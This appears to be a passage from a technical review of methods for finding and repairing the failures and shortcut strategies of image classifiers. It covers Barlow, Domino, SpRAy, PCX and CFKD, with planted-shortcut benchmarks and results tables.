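*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) describes failures with features from a neural network instead of an embedding shared with text. Its method, Barlow, takes the features from the second-to-last layer of a robust ResNet-50, like the one Neuhaus and colleagues used, because people find the features of such networks easier to recognise. To study false positives, Barlow collects all the images that the inspected model assigned to a class. It keeps the 20 features that carry the most information about whether the prediction was wrong, and uses them to fit a decision tree with a depth of at most three. Each leaf of the tree is a group of images with its own error rate and share of the class's errors.

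One example uses ImageNet images that an ordinary ResNet-50 classified as a Rhodesian ridgeback, a breed of dog. The model was wrong about 20.9 per cent of them. A single question about a feature that responds to dog collars isolated a group in which 31.8 per cent of the predictions were wrong. This group contained 45.6 per cent of all the false positives. These figures imply that the group held about 30 per cent of the images and that the error rate among the others was about 16 per cent.

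The absence of a collar distinguishes these false positives. An analyst can use it to decide which "ridgeback" predictions to distrust, but it doesn't explain why the network classified the dogs as ridgebacks, since a missing collar can't have raised the score. Singla and colleagues describe the link between the missing collar and the errors as a correlation.

Barlow falls between slice discovery and strategy groups because its features come from a robust network, which may or may not be the model being inspected. If it is, the features are that model's own activations; otherwise, Singla and colleagues treat them as attributes of the data. In both cases, the tree uses how strongly a feature is present, not how much it contributed to the class score. Neuhaus and colleagues accounted for that contribution by multiplying the activations by the class weights.

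Barlow also does worse on false positives than on missed objects. Singla and colleagues counted the classes in which the tree's most important group had an error rate at least 10 percentage points above the average and contained at least 20 per cent of the errors. For an ordinary ResNet-50 and a tree with a single question, this was 21 per cent of classes when they grouped images by prediction, where the errors are false positives, and 60 per cent when they grouped them by label, where the errors are missed objects. With three levels of questions, the figures were 65 and 90 per cent.

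Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, come closer to the decision. They require the errors in a slice to be "wrong for the same reason", and they take the reason to be the training images that most affected the model's error. When we consider only the last layer's weights, their method groups two images if this product is large:

[(y − p) · (y′ − p′)] × (a · a′)

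Here y is a list with 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere, p is the list of predicted probabilities, a is the activation, and primes mark the second image. The first factor is large when the model confused the same classes in the same direction for both images, and the second is large when their activations are similar. Grass in both images can therefore increase the product even if it didn't affect either score. When the model is confident and correct, y − p is almost zero, which leaves little information for grouping the image.

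### Two slices with one cause, and one slice with two

Suppose a network mistakes three pictures of oranges for lemons. In this invented table, the middle column describes what each picture shows, and the last column lists how much two concepts added to the lead of "lemon" over "orange".

| Picture | Appearance (bowl, tree) | Contribution to the lead (peel, wedge) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Oranges in a bowl | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |
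| 2. Oranges on a tree | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |
| 3. Oranges in a bowl with a folded napkin | 1, 0 | 0, 2 |

If the test set had many pictures like 1 and 2, slice discovery would produce two slices, oranges in bowls and oranges on trees, although peel texture caused both sets of errors. An analyst would probably respond by collecting more photographs of those two scenes. The network might still misclassify oranges in a shop crate, and the slices would not reveal this if the test set contained no crates. Grouping by evidence puts pictures 1 and 2 together and suggests training on orange peel in any setting.

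An experiment in *HiBug2* (2025) suggests that one weakness may affect several slices. Fixing a classifier's errors on white, sitting teddy bears also improved its accuracy on overlapping slices, such as those for other white teddy bears. But overlapping slices also look alike, so this is weak evidence that the classifier used the same features for all of them.

Conversely, pictures 1 and 3 would share the slice "oranges in bowls", but the network accepted one for its peel and the other for the wedge shape of the napkin. More photographs of fruit bowls wouldn't necessarily stop it from relying on wedges. Similarly, the aeroplanes in PASCAL VOC look much the same in flight whether or not the network relied on the padding at the border.

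In the Waterbirds dataset, most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds on water, so researchers usually treat "landbirds on water" as one error slice. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) found in *CB-SLICE* that their model classified about 80 per cent of these birds correctly, so the background can't be the whole explanation. In one group of false positives, landbirds classified as waterbirds, the model had wrongly predicted that the birds were medium-sized. About 94 per cent of the medium-sized birds in the data are waterbirds, and the researchers attribute the error to the predicted size and the lake background together. They could trace the error this way because their model, unlike ordinary classifiers, classifies an image using only the named concepts it predicts.

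### Whether slices lead people to correct hypotheses

A slice is only useful if the person looking at it draws the right conclusion. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested whether people do in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), with 15 computer science students. The model was a ResNet-18 that detected objects in everyday photographs. For each slice of 20 pictures, the students wrote down the kind of picture on which they thought the model did badly. A third of the slices came from Domino, a third from PlaneSpot (a method that uses a two-dimensional map of the images), and a third were random selections of errors.

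The researchers then searched for new pictures that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a hypothesis as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points lower than on pictures of the object in general. They found enough pictures to check 136 of the 180 hypotheses.

| Source of the slice | Correct hypotheses | Pictures matching the description (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
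| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. More surprisingly, the number of matching pictures in a slice was almost unrelated to whether the hypothesis was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 pictures matched, 60 per cent of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61 per cent for all the slices from the two algorithms.

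Johnson and colleagues suspect that the algorithms pick out the errors within a group and leave out the correct predictions. Suppose a model misses the giraffe in 40 of 200 photographs taken through a fence, the same rate as without a fence. An algorithm that looks for errors could put 20 of the 40 into a slice. Every picture in the slice would show a fence, even though the fence doesn't affect the model's error rate. The same could happen when someone looks only at the false positives in a strategy group, so it is important to include the correct predictions too.

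People also disagreed about what they saw. Three students described each slice, and all three meant the same thing for only a quarter of the algorithms' slices. The study covers missed objects, not false positives, and the participants weren't experts on the pictures or the model.

Singla and colleagues had earlier tried Barlow with 14 machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft. Ten of them could describe the features in both of the classes they inspected, and most of the group were enthusiastic. But the study didn't check whether the descriptions were true of the model, and Johnson's results show why that check matters.

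### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

*HiBug2* reports that there is no standard way to evaluate slice discovery, and recent figures support this. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares methods by precision-at-10 on Waterbirds, CelebA (faces) and NICO++ (objects in various contexts, with three strengths of correlation between object and context). Its own method, also called GH-ESD, has a language model propose descriptions of likely failures and a second model score how well each image fits them. It keeps a description only if errors become more common as the fit improves. FACTS, an earlier method, strengthens a model's biases before looking for slices.

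| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.24–0.27 |
| FACTS | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.56–0.62 |
| GH-ESD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64–0.69 |

Domino scored much lower on Waterbirds in tests by Konforti and colleagues. It scored 0.53 with an ordinary network and 0.62 on one version of their concept-based model, where their own method, CB-SLICE, scored 0.83. Neither paper explains the difference from the earlier results, but part of it may be because Konforti and colleagues drew their validation images from the biased training set, which would leave few landbirds on water to find. Scores from different papers are therefore not comparable, even for the same method and dataset.

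Zhang, Wang and colleagues also built a benchmark from naturally occurring errors. They ran four object detectors and a segmentation network on more than 12,000 images and collected every false positive and every miss. Three experts defined 42 kinds of failure, such as a dumpster that looks like a truck, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to them. For detection, GH-ESD scored 0.73 and HiBug2 0.63. Both did worse on false positives (0.64 and 0.51) than on misses (0.79 and 0.72).

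The benchmark's creators invented the winning method themselves, so an independent comparison would be useful. The benchmark also gives a method a higher score for agreeing with experts about what the errors look like. The experts may be right that a dumpster resembles a truck but not know which part of the resemblance the detector used. Checking this requires a network whose strategies are already known, as in tests with planted shortcuts.

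### When to use which

Slice discovery is the obvious choice when the model's layers are inaccessible, for example when a company offers its classifier only as an online service. It can also use information from outside the image. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) applies it to medical classifiers, using written reports or patient data as well as images. Slice discovery also suits errors caused by labelling mistakes. An expert using the slicing tool *VISLIX* (2025) noticed that some of a car detector's apparent errors were real cars that the labeller had missed.

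Strategy groups are better for finding a shortcut that mostly gives correct answers. The Fisher vector classifier recognised horses by a source tag, and since it classified the tagged horses correctly, they would not form an error slice. Slice discovery may still find such a shortcut through images where it fails. Eyuboglu and colleagues cite networks that detect collapsed lungs by the chest drain used to treat them, and these networks make many errors on patients without a drain. But this works only if the test set contains enough such images. On ImageNet, the network's reliance on the hummingbird feeder might never produce an error slice, although it would already be visible in many correctly classified hummingbird images.

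An analyst with access to the network's layers can use both kinds of grouping. If slice discovery finds that the network often mistakes oranges on trees for lemons, the analyst can compare the evidence behind these mistakes with the evidence for the oranges on trees that it classified correctly. If there is no consistent difference, the slice still shows where the network fails, but the tree may not be the cause.

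## Testing the groups against known strategies

Nobody knows for certain which strategies a network uses on ordinary photographs, so there is usually nothing to check the groups against. Researchers can create a known strategy by planting a shortcut. They add a feature to some of the training images of one class, train a network, and confirm that the network relies on the feature. Then they apply the grouping method and count how many of the images with the added feature fall into the same group.

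Researchers need to confirm that the network uses the planted feature, because if the network ignores it, a method that finds no group for it is right. They usually check this by testing the network on images with and without the feature. In an extreme case from *This looks more like that* (2021), a network trained with a planted artefact classified every test image correctly when the artefact was present, but only 6.3 per cent when it was absent.

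### Coloured digits

MNIST is a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits, normally white on black. In the easiest test, half of the zeros are red and all the remaining digits are white. The network can recognise a red zero by its colour alone but needs the shape to recognise a white one. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, applied SpRAy to the zeros and got two distinct clusters in a t-SNE plot, one red and one white. Both groups are large here, and the colour covers the whole digit.

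Anders and colleagues made the task harder by colouring only 20 per cent of one digit's images. They trained ten networks, each with a different digit coloured, then coloured every validation image to see which networks had learned to use the colour. Accuracy was 98 to 99 per cent on the ordinary images, but on the coloured ones it fell below 30 per cent for the networks trained with coloured 0s, 3s, 6s, 7s and 9s. These networks tended to predict the digit that had been coloured in training. SpRAy separated the coloured images from the white ones in all five cases. The networks for 2 and 4 had barely learned to use the colour, if at all, so there was little for SpRAy to detect.

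The network for 8 often mistook coloured digits for eights, but SpRAy showed no sign of a shortcut. For 1, the coloured images formed a clear group, although the colour caused comparatively few errors. This may be because the heatmaps kept the red, green and blue values separate, so a coloured digit and a white one could have different heatmaps even if the network would have classified both the same way.

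### Nine networks with a known shortcut

Delzer and Bender's main experiments, published in April 2026, are much closer to practice. The researchers trained ResNet-18 networks on five datasets, each with two classes and one known shortcut.

| Dataset | Classes | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | dark or bright square | brightness of the background |
| Smiling | celebrities not smiling or smiling | opacity of a watermark |
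| Blond | celebrities not blond or blond | gender |
| Camelyon17 | healthy tissue or breast cancer metastases | colour cast, which depends on the hospital |
| Follicles | primordial or growing ovarian follicles | size of the follicle |

The researchers used Follicles unchanged. For each of the other datasets, they made two versions with 1,000 images. The shortcut was symmetric across the classes in one version and asymmetric in the other.

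| Version | Class | Faint watermark | Bold watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | not smiling | 490 | 10 |
| Symmetric | smiling | 10 | 490 |
| Asymmetric | not smiling | 250 | 250 |
| Asymmetric | smiling | 490 | 10 |

In the symmetric version, the watermark alone gives the right answer for 98 per cent of the images. In the asymmetric version, a bold watermark nearly always means "not smiling", while a faint one is weaker evidence for "smiling". Each rare group has ten images, eight for training and two for validation.

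The networks relied on the shortcuts to different degrees. The network for symmetric Squares classified 97.5 per cent of the validation images correctly. On a test set with equal numbers from all four groups, its accuracy fell to 51.1 per cent overall and 1.8 per cent in the worst group. A network that used only the background would score about the same, since it would be right about two groups and wrong about the other two. For symmetric Blond, accuracy averaged 72.7 per cent over the four groups and was 38.2 per cent in the worst. This network must have used hair as well as gender, so its strategies were probably less distinct.

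### Turning clusters into labels

For each class, Delzer and Bender calculated the relevances of the training and validation images in various layers and computed SpRAy's eigenvectors. The four clustering algorithms they then tried almost never gave usable groups, so they plotted the images with t-SNE and UMAP and drew boundaries around the clusters by hand. They looked at the images in each cluster to decide which value of the shortcut it represented, such as a faint or a bold watermark.

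They suspect that the algorithms failed because the groups differed so much in size. An invented example with k-means shows how this can happen. Suppose 490 images are spread evenly between 0 and 10 on a line, and ten more lie at 14. K-means tries to minimise the total squared distance between the images and the centres of their clusters. With two clusters, separating the ten images from the rest gives a total of about 4,080. Cutting the large group in half and adding the ten images to the upper half gives about 1,430, so k-means wrongly splits the large group.

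Drawing the clusters by hand avoids this, but the result depends on the plot and the person drawing them. UMAP often broke the large group into several islands. With t-SNE, the images tended to form a continuous band ordered by the shortcut, with no obvious place to divide. Delzer and Bender already knew what they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could have produced the same labels.

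For each group they drew, they report how many images it contained and what share had the right label. We can use these figures and the true group sizes to work out how many members of each rare group they found.

| Dataset | Rare group | Images with this label | Share correct | True members found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | dark square, dark background | 10 | 100% | 10 of 10 |
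| Squares, symmetric | bright square, bright background | 11 | 82% | 9 of 10 |
| Squares, asymmetric | bright square, dark background | 9 | 100% | 9 of 10 |
| Smiling, symmetric | not smiling, bold watermark | 30 | 20% | 6 of 10 |
| Smiling, symmetric | smiling, faint watermark | 12 | 58% | 7 of 10 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | metastases, rarer hospital | 11 | 73% | 8 of 10 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | metastases, rarer hospital | 11 | 82% | 9 of 10 |
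| Follicles | primordial, large | 92 | 76% | 70 of 125 |
| Follicles | growing, small | 145 | 63% | 92 of 114 |

The paper gives two different sets of group sizes for Follicles, and these figures use the set that accompanies the results. Both versions of Blond, asymmetric Smiling, and the healthy class of symmetric Camelyon17 are missing because the researchers got no usable labels for them.

The share of correct labels is a misleading measure for the common groups, even though it is much higher there, at 99 per cent or more in most cases. SpRAy led to the right watermark label for 472 of the 500 unsmiling faces in symmetric Smiling, whereas labelling every watermark faint would have been right for 490.

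### Why the match was poor

The labels got worse as the shortcut became harder to identify. The background of a Squares image is either mostly dark or mostly bright. A person's gender shows in many smaller features, such as a beard, make-up or the shape of the chin, and the network may use different ones for different faces. The colour cast in Camelyon17 is simple but often faint, and many follicles are close to the boundary between small and large.

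The result for Smiling surprised Delzer and Bender, because SpRAy had found the source tag on the horse photographs. But only some of those photographs had the tag, whereas every face image has a watermark, whose opacity varies. The watermark also covers a small part of the image and can blend into the background.

The small size of the rare groups probably made this worse, since ten varied faces may not have enough in common to form a cluster. Delzer and Bender didn't repeat a test with the same shortcut and a larger rare group, so we can't tell how much of the failure was due to size. But size can't have been the only cause, because evenly divided classes also got poor labels. The healthy class in asymmetric Camelyon17 contained 250 images from each hospital, and only 67 per cent of the labels were right, when guessing would give 50. Asymmetric Smiling and asymmetric Blond also had one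 evenly divided class each, and neither gave usable labels.

SpRAy sometimes grouped the images by something other than the planted shortcut. A few Camelyon17 images have a black bar across them. In the symmetric version, all of these happened to be in the healthy class, where the bar stood out more than the colour cast did. SpRAy also often grouped the Blond images by background colour instead of gender. The researchers think the background had become correlated with hair colour by chance when they selected the images. A network can learn shortcuts besides the planted one. If this network used the background, grouping the images by it was correct, but the test still counted it as a failure.

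The choice of layer mattered more than any other setting. A layer in the middle of the network worked best for Squares, while the last layers before the output usually worked best for the other datasets. Heatmaps that made sense to a person often gave poor clusters on the celebrity faces, and worse-looking heatmaps often gave good clusters on Squares. Delzer and Bender conclude that the heatmaps need to be consistent within each group and different between groups.

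The test also has a more basic weakness, which is that the true labels record which feature an image has, not whether the network used it. In seven of the nine versions, the network classified every training image correctly, even in the rare groups, where the shortcut pointed to the wrong class. It had presumably memorised other details of those images. A stricter test would measure how much the class score changes between copies of each image with and without the shortcut, which would be easy to do for an artificial watermark.

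### Why rare images matter for false positives

Images in which a shortcut causes a false positive are probably rare, because a feature that was common outside the class in the training data would be a poor shortcut.

Suppose a network classifies 1,000 test images as "hummingbird", 300 of them because they show a feeder. A garden owner then connects the same network to a camera pointed at a feeder.

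| Images accepted because of the feeder | Test set | Garden camera |
|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird at the feeder | 297 | 500 |
| Empty feeder | 3 | 1,500 |
| Share that are false positives | 1% | 75% |

SpRAy might well find a feeder group in the test set, because 300 images are enough to form one. But the three images of empty feeders couldn't form a separate group. If SpRAy links each image to its seven nearest neighbours (about the natural logarithm of 1,000), each empty-feeder image can link to only two others of its kind, so at least five of its links must go to other images. The analyst would see a group of hummingbirds at feeders in which 99 per cent of the predictions are right.

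If the analyst selects images by label instead, as in the horse study, the group won't include any pictures of empty feeders. Either way, the analyst needs more pictures of empty feeders to find out how often the shortcut causes mistakes.

### Repairing a network with cluster labels

Many methods for removing a shortcut need to know which training images contain it. If cluster labels are good enough for this, they are useful even with some mistakes. Delzer and Bender therefore repaired their networks twice, once with the true labels and once with the labels from SpRAy, using four methods:

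- *Projection* (P-ClArC) finds the direction in a layer's activations that represents the shortcut and sets every image to the same value along it.
- *Sensitivity penalty* (RR-ClArC) trains the network further while penalising it if its output changes along that direction.
- *Group reweighting* (Group DRO) trains it further with more weight on the groups where it does worst.
- *Last-layer refitting* (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on equal numbers of images from each group.

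The table gives the average accuracy over the four groups of test images, first with true labels and then with cluster labels.

| Dataset | Before repair | Projection | Sensitivity penalty | Group reweighting | Last-layer refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 78.6, 76.1 | 79.6, 86.8 | 61.3, 64.2 | 52.1, 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 85.2, 76.2 | 92.4, 90.4 | 77.1, 76.8 | 73.9, 68.8 |
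| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 65.9, 64.6 | 68.7, 57.0 | 56.3, 59.6 | 57.5, 54.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.5, 76.5 | 75.1, 75.8 | 81.0, 77.0 | 81.8, 77.5 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 76.6, 78.3 | 79.8, 68.8 | 79.2, 73.5 | 82.7, 76.1 |

Cluster labels gave lower accuracy in 14 of the 20 comparisons and higher accuracy in five. With these labels, the sensitivity penalty left the Follicles network worse than before the repair. All the other repairs with cluster labels improved on the original network, some only slightly. The researchers could test cluster labels on only five of the nine versions because they had no adequate set for the other four, which is a more serious failure than losing a few percentage points of accuracy.

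The table is weak evidence about how much the wrong labels reduced accuracy. For symmetric Squares, only three of the 1,000 labels were wrong, yet the accuracy with the sensitivity penalty differed by 7.2 points. Chance can therefore produce differences as large as most of those in the table.

Delzer and Bender blame the tiny validation sets they used to choose settings. If a badly repaired network is right about any one rare image 30 per cent of the time, it will be right about both rare validation images 9 per cent of the time. If the researchers try 20 such settings independently, there is an 85 per cent chance that at least one gets both right by luck. Wrong labels add to the problem. For symmetric Smiling, another of the 20 highest-ranked networks with the sensitivity penalty did about as well on the test set as the best one trained with true labels, but the mislabelled validation images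 had led the researchers to pick a worse one.

A fifth method, *counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD), needs no group labels. It alters each image just enough to change the network's prediction, and a teacher then judges whether the class has really changed. For example, if a bolder watermark on an unsmiling face changes the prediction to "smiling", the teacher still labels the image "not smiling". CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with the teacher's label, which supplies the rare images that were missing.

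CFKD had the highest average accuracy in six of the nine versions, even though the other methods had the true labels. For symmetric Smiling it reached 79.6 per cent. For asymmetric Blond, where SpRAy gave no usable labels, CFKD raised the average from 76.2 to 87.2 per cent, while no other method got above 78.6, even with the true labels. But CFKD made no difference to the average for asymmetric Camelyon17, and the researchers couldn't find out why.

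The comparison also favours CFKD in one respect, because the teacher standing in for a human expert was a network trained on data without the shortcut. CFKD therefore received information about the right answers through its teacher. Bender is also one of CFKD's inventors, so an independent comparison would be useful.

### Tests of prototypes and the strategic cluster graph

In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) tested both SpRAy and PCX on planted shortcuts. They added a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, to pictures of melanoma, and a timestamp to pictures of diseased digestive tracts. They brightened chest X-rays of enlarged hearts and added static noise to heart recordings.

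With pixel heatmaps, SpRAy grouped together the images that contained the black circle, which is always in the same place. Images with a ruler, which was already in some of the melanoma pictures, were scattered across the plot and formed a cluster only when the researchers used relevances from a hidden layer. This fits the earlier finding that hidden layers are better for objects whose position varies between images.

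PCX was useful for a different kind of shortcut, one that dominates the class, such as the timestamp or the static noise. Pahde and colleagues found that searching for channels the network uses in an unusual way may miss these shortcuts. If the network relies on the timestamp for most of the images, that use isn't unusual. Inspecting PCX's prototypes can still reveal such a shortcut, and the researchers found the brightness and the static noise this way.

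This is evidence that PCX can draw attention to a planted shortcut. It doesn't show what share of the affected images PCX assigns to the right prototype, because the researchers judged the groups from plots and examples. Their accuracy figures are for a later step, in which they fitted a direction to images known to contain the artefact and ranked the other images along it. A person can check the highest-ranked images, correct their labels and fit the direction again, which might also improve the cluster labels in a study like Delzer and Bender's. Some of the highest-ranked images contained rulers or pacemakers that were missing from the labels treated as ground truth.

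The original PCX study doesn't fill this gap. Dreyer and colleagues didn't plant the carton watermark, so they had no complete list of the decisions it affected. The known groups in their coverage test were whole classes.

The published strategic cluster graphs show ordinary ImageNet classes, so there are no known strategies to check them against. The user studies of CRAFT tested its concepts but not the map. Researchers could easily plant a known strategy by adding a watermark to some of the lemons and a few oranges, then measure how far each image's lemon score fell when they removed the watermark. The images with the largest falls should share a colour on the map.

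This could fail even if the network relied heavily on the watermark. NMF might not extract a concept for it, or peel might always contribute slightly more, in which case the watermark would have no colour. A user test could then show some people the map and others only the misclassified oranges, and compare how often each group named the watermark as the cause.
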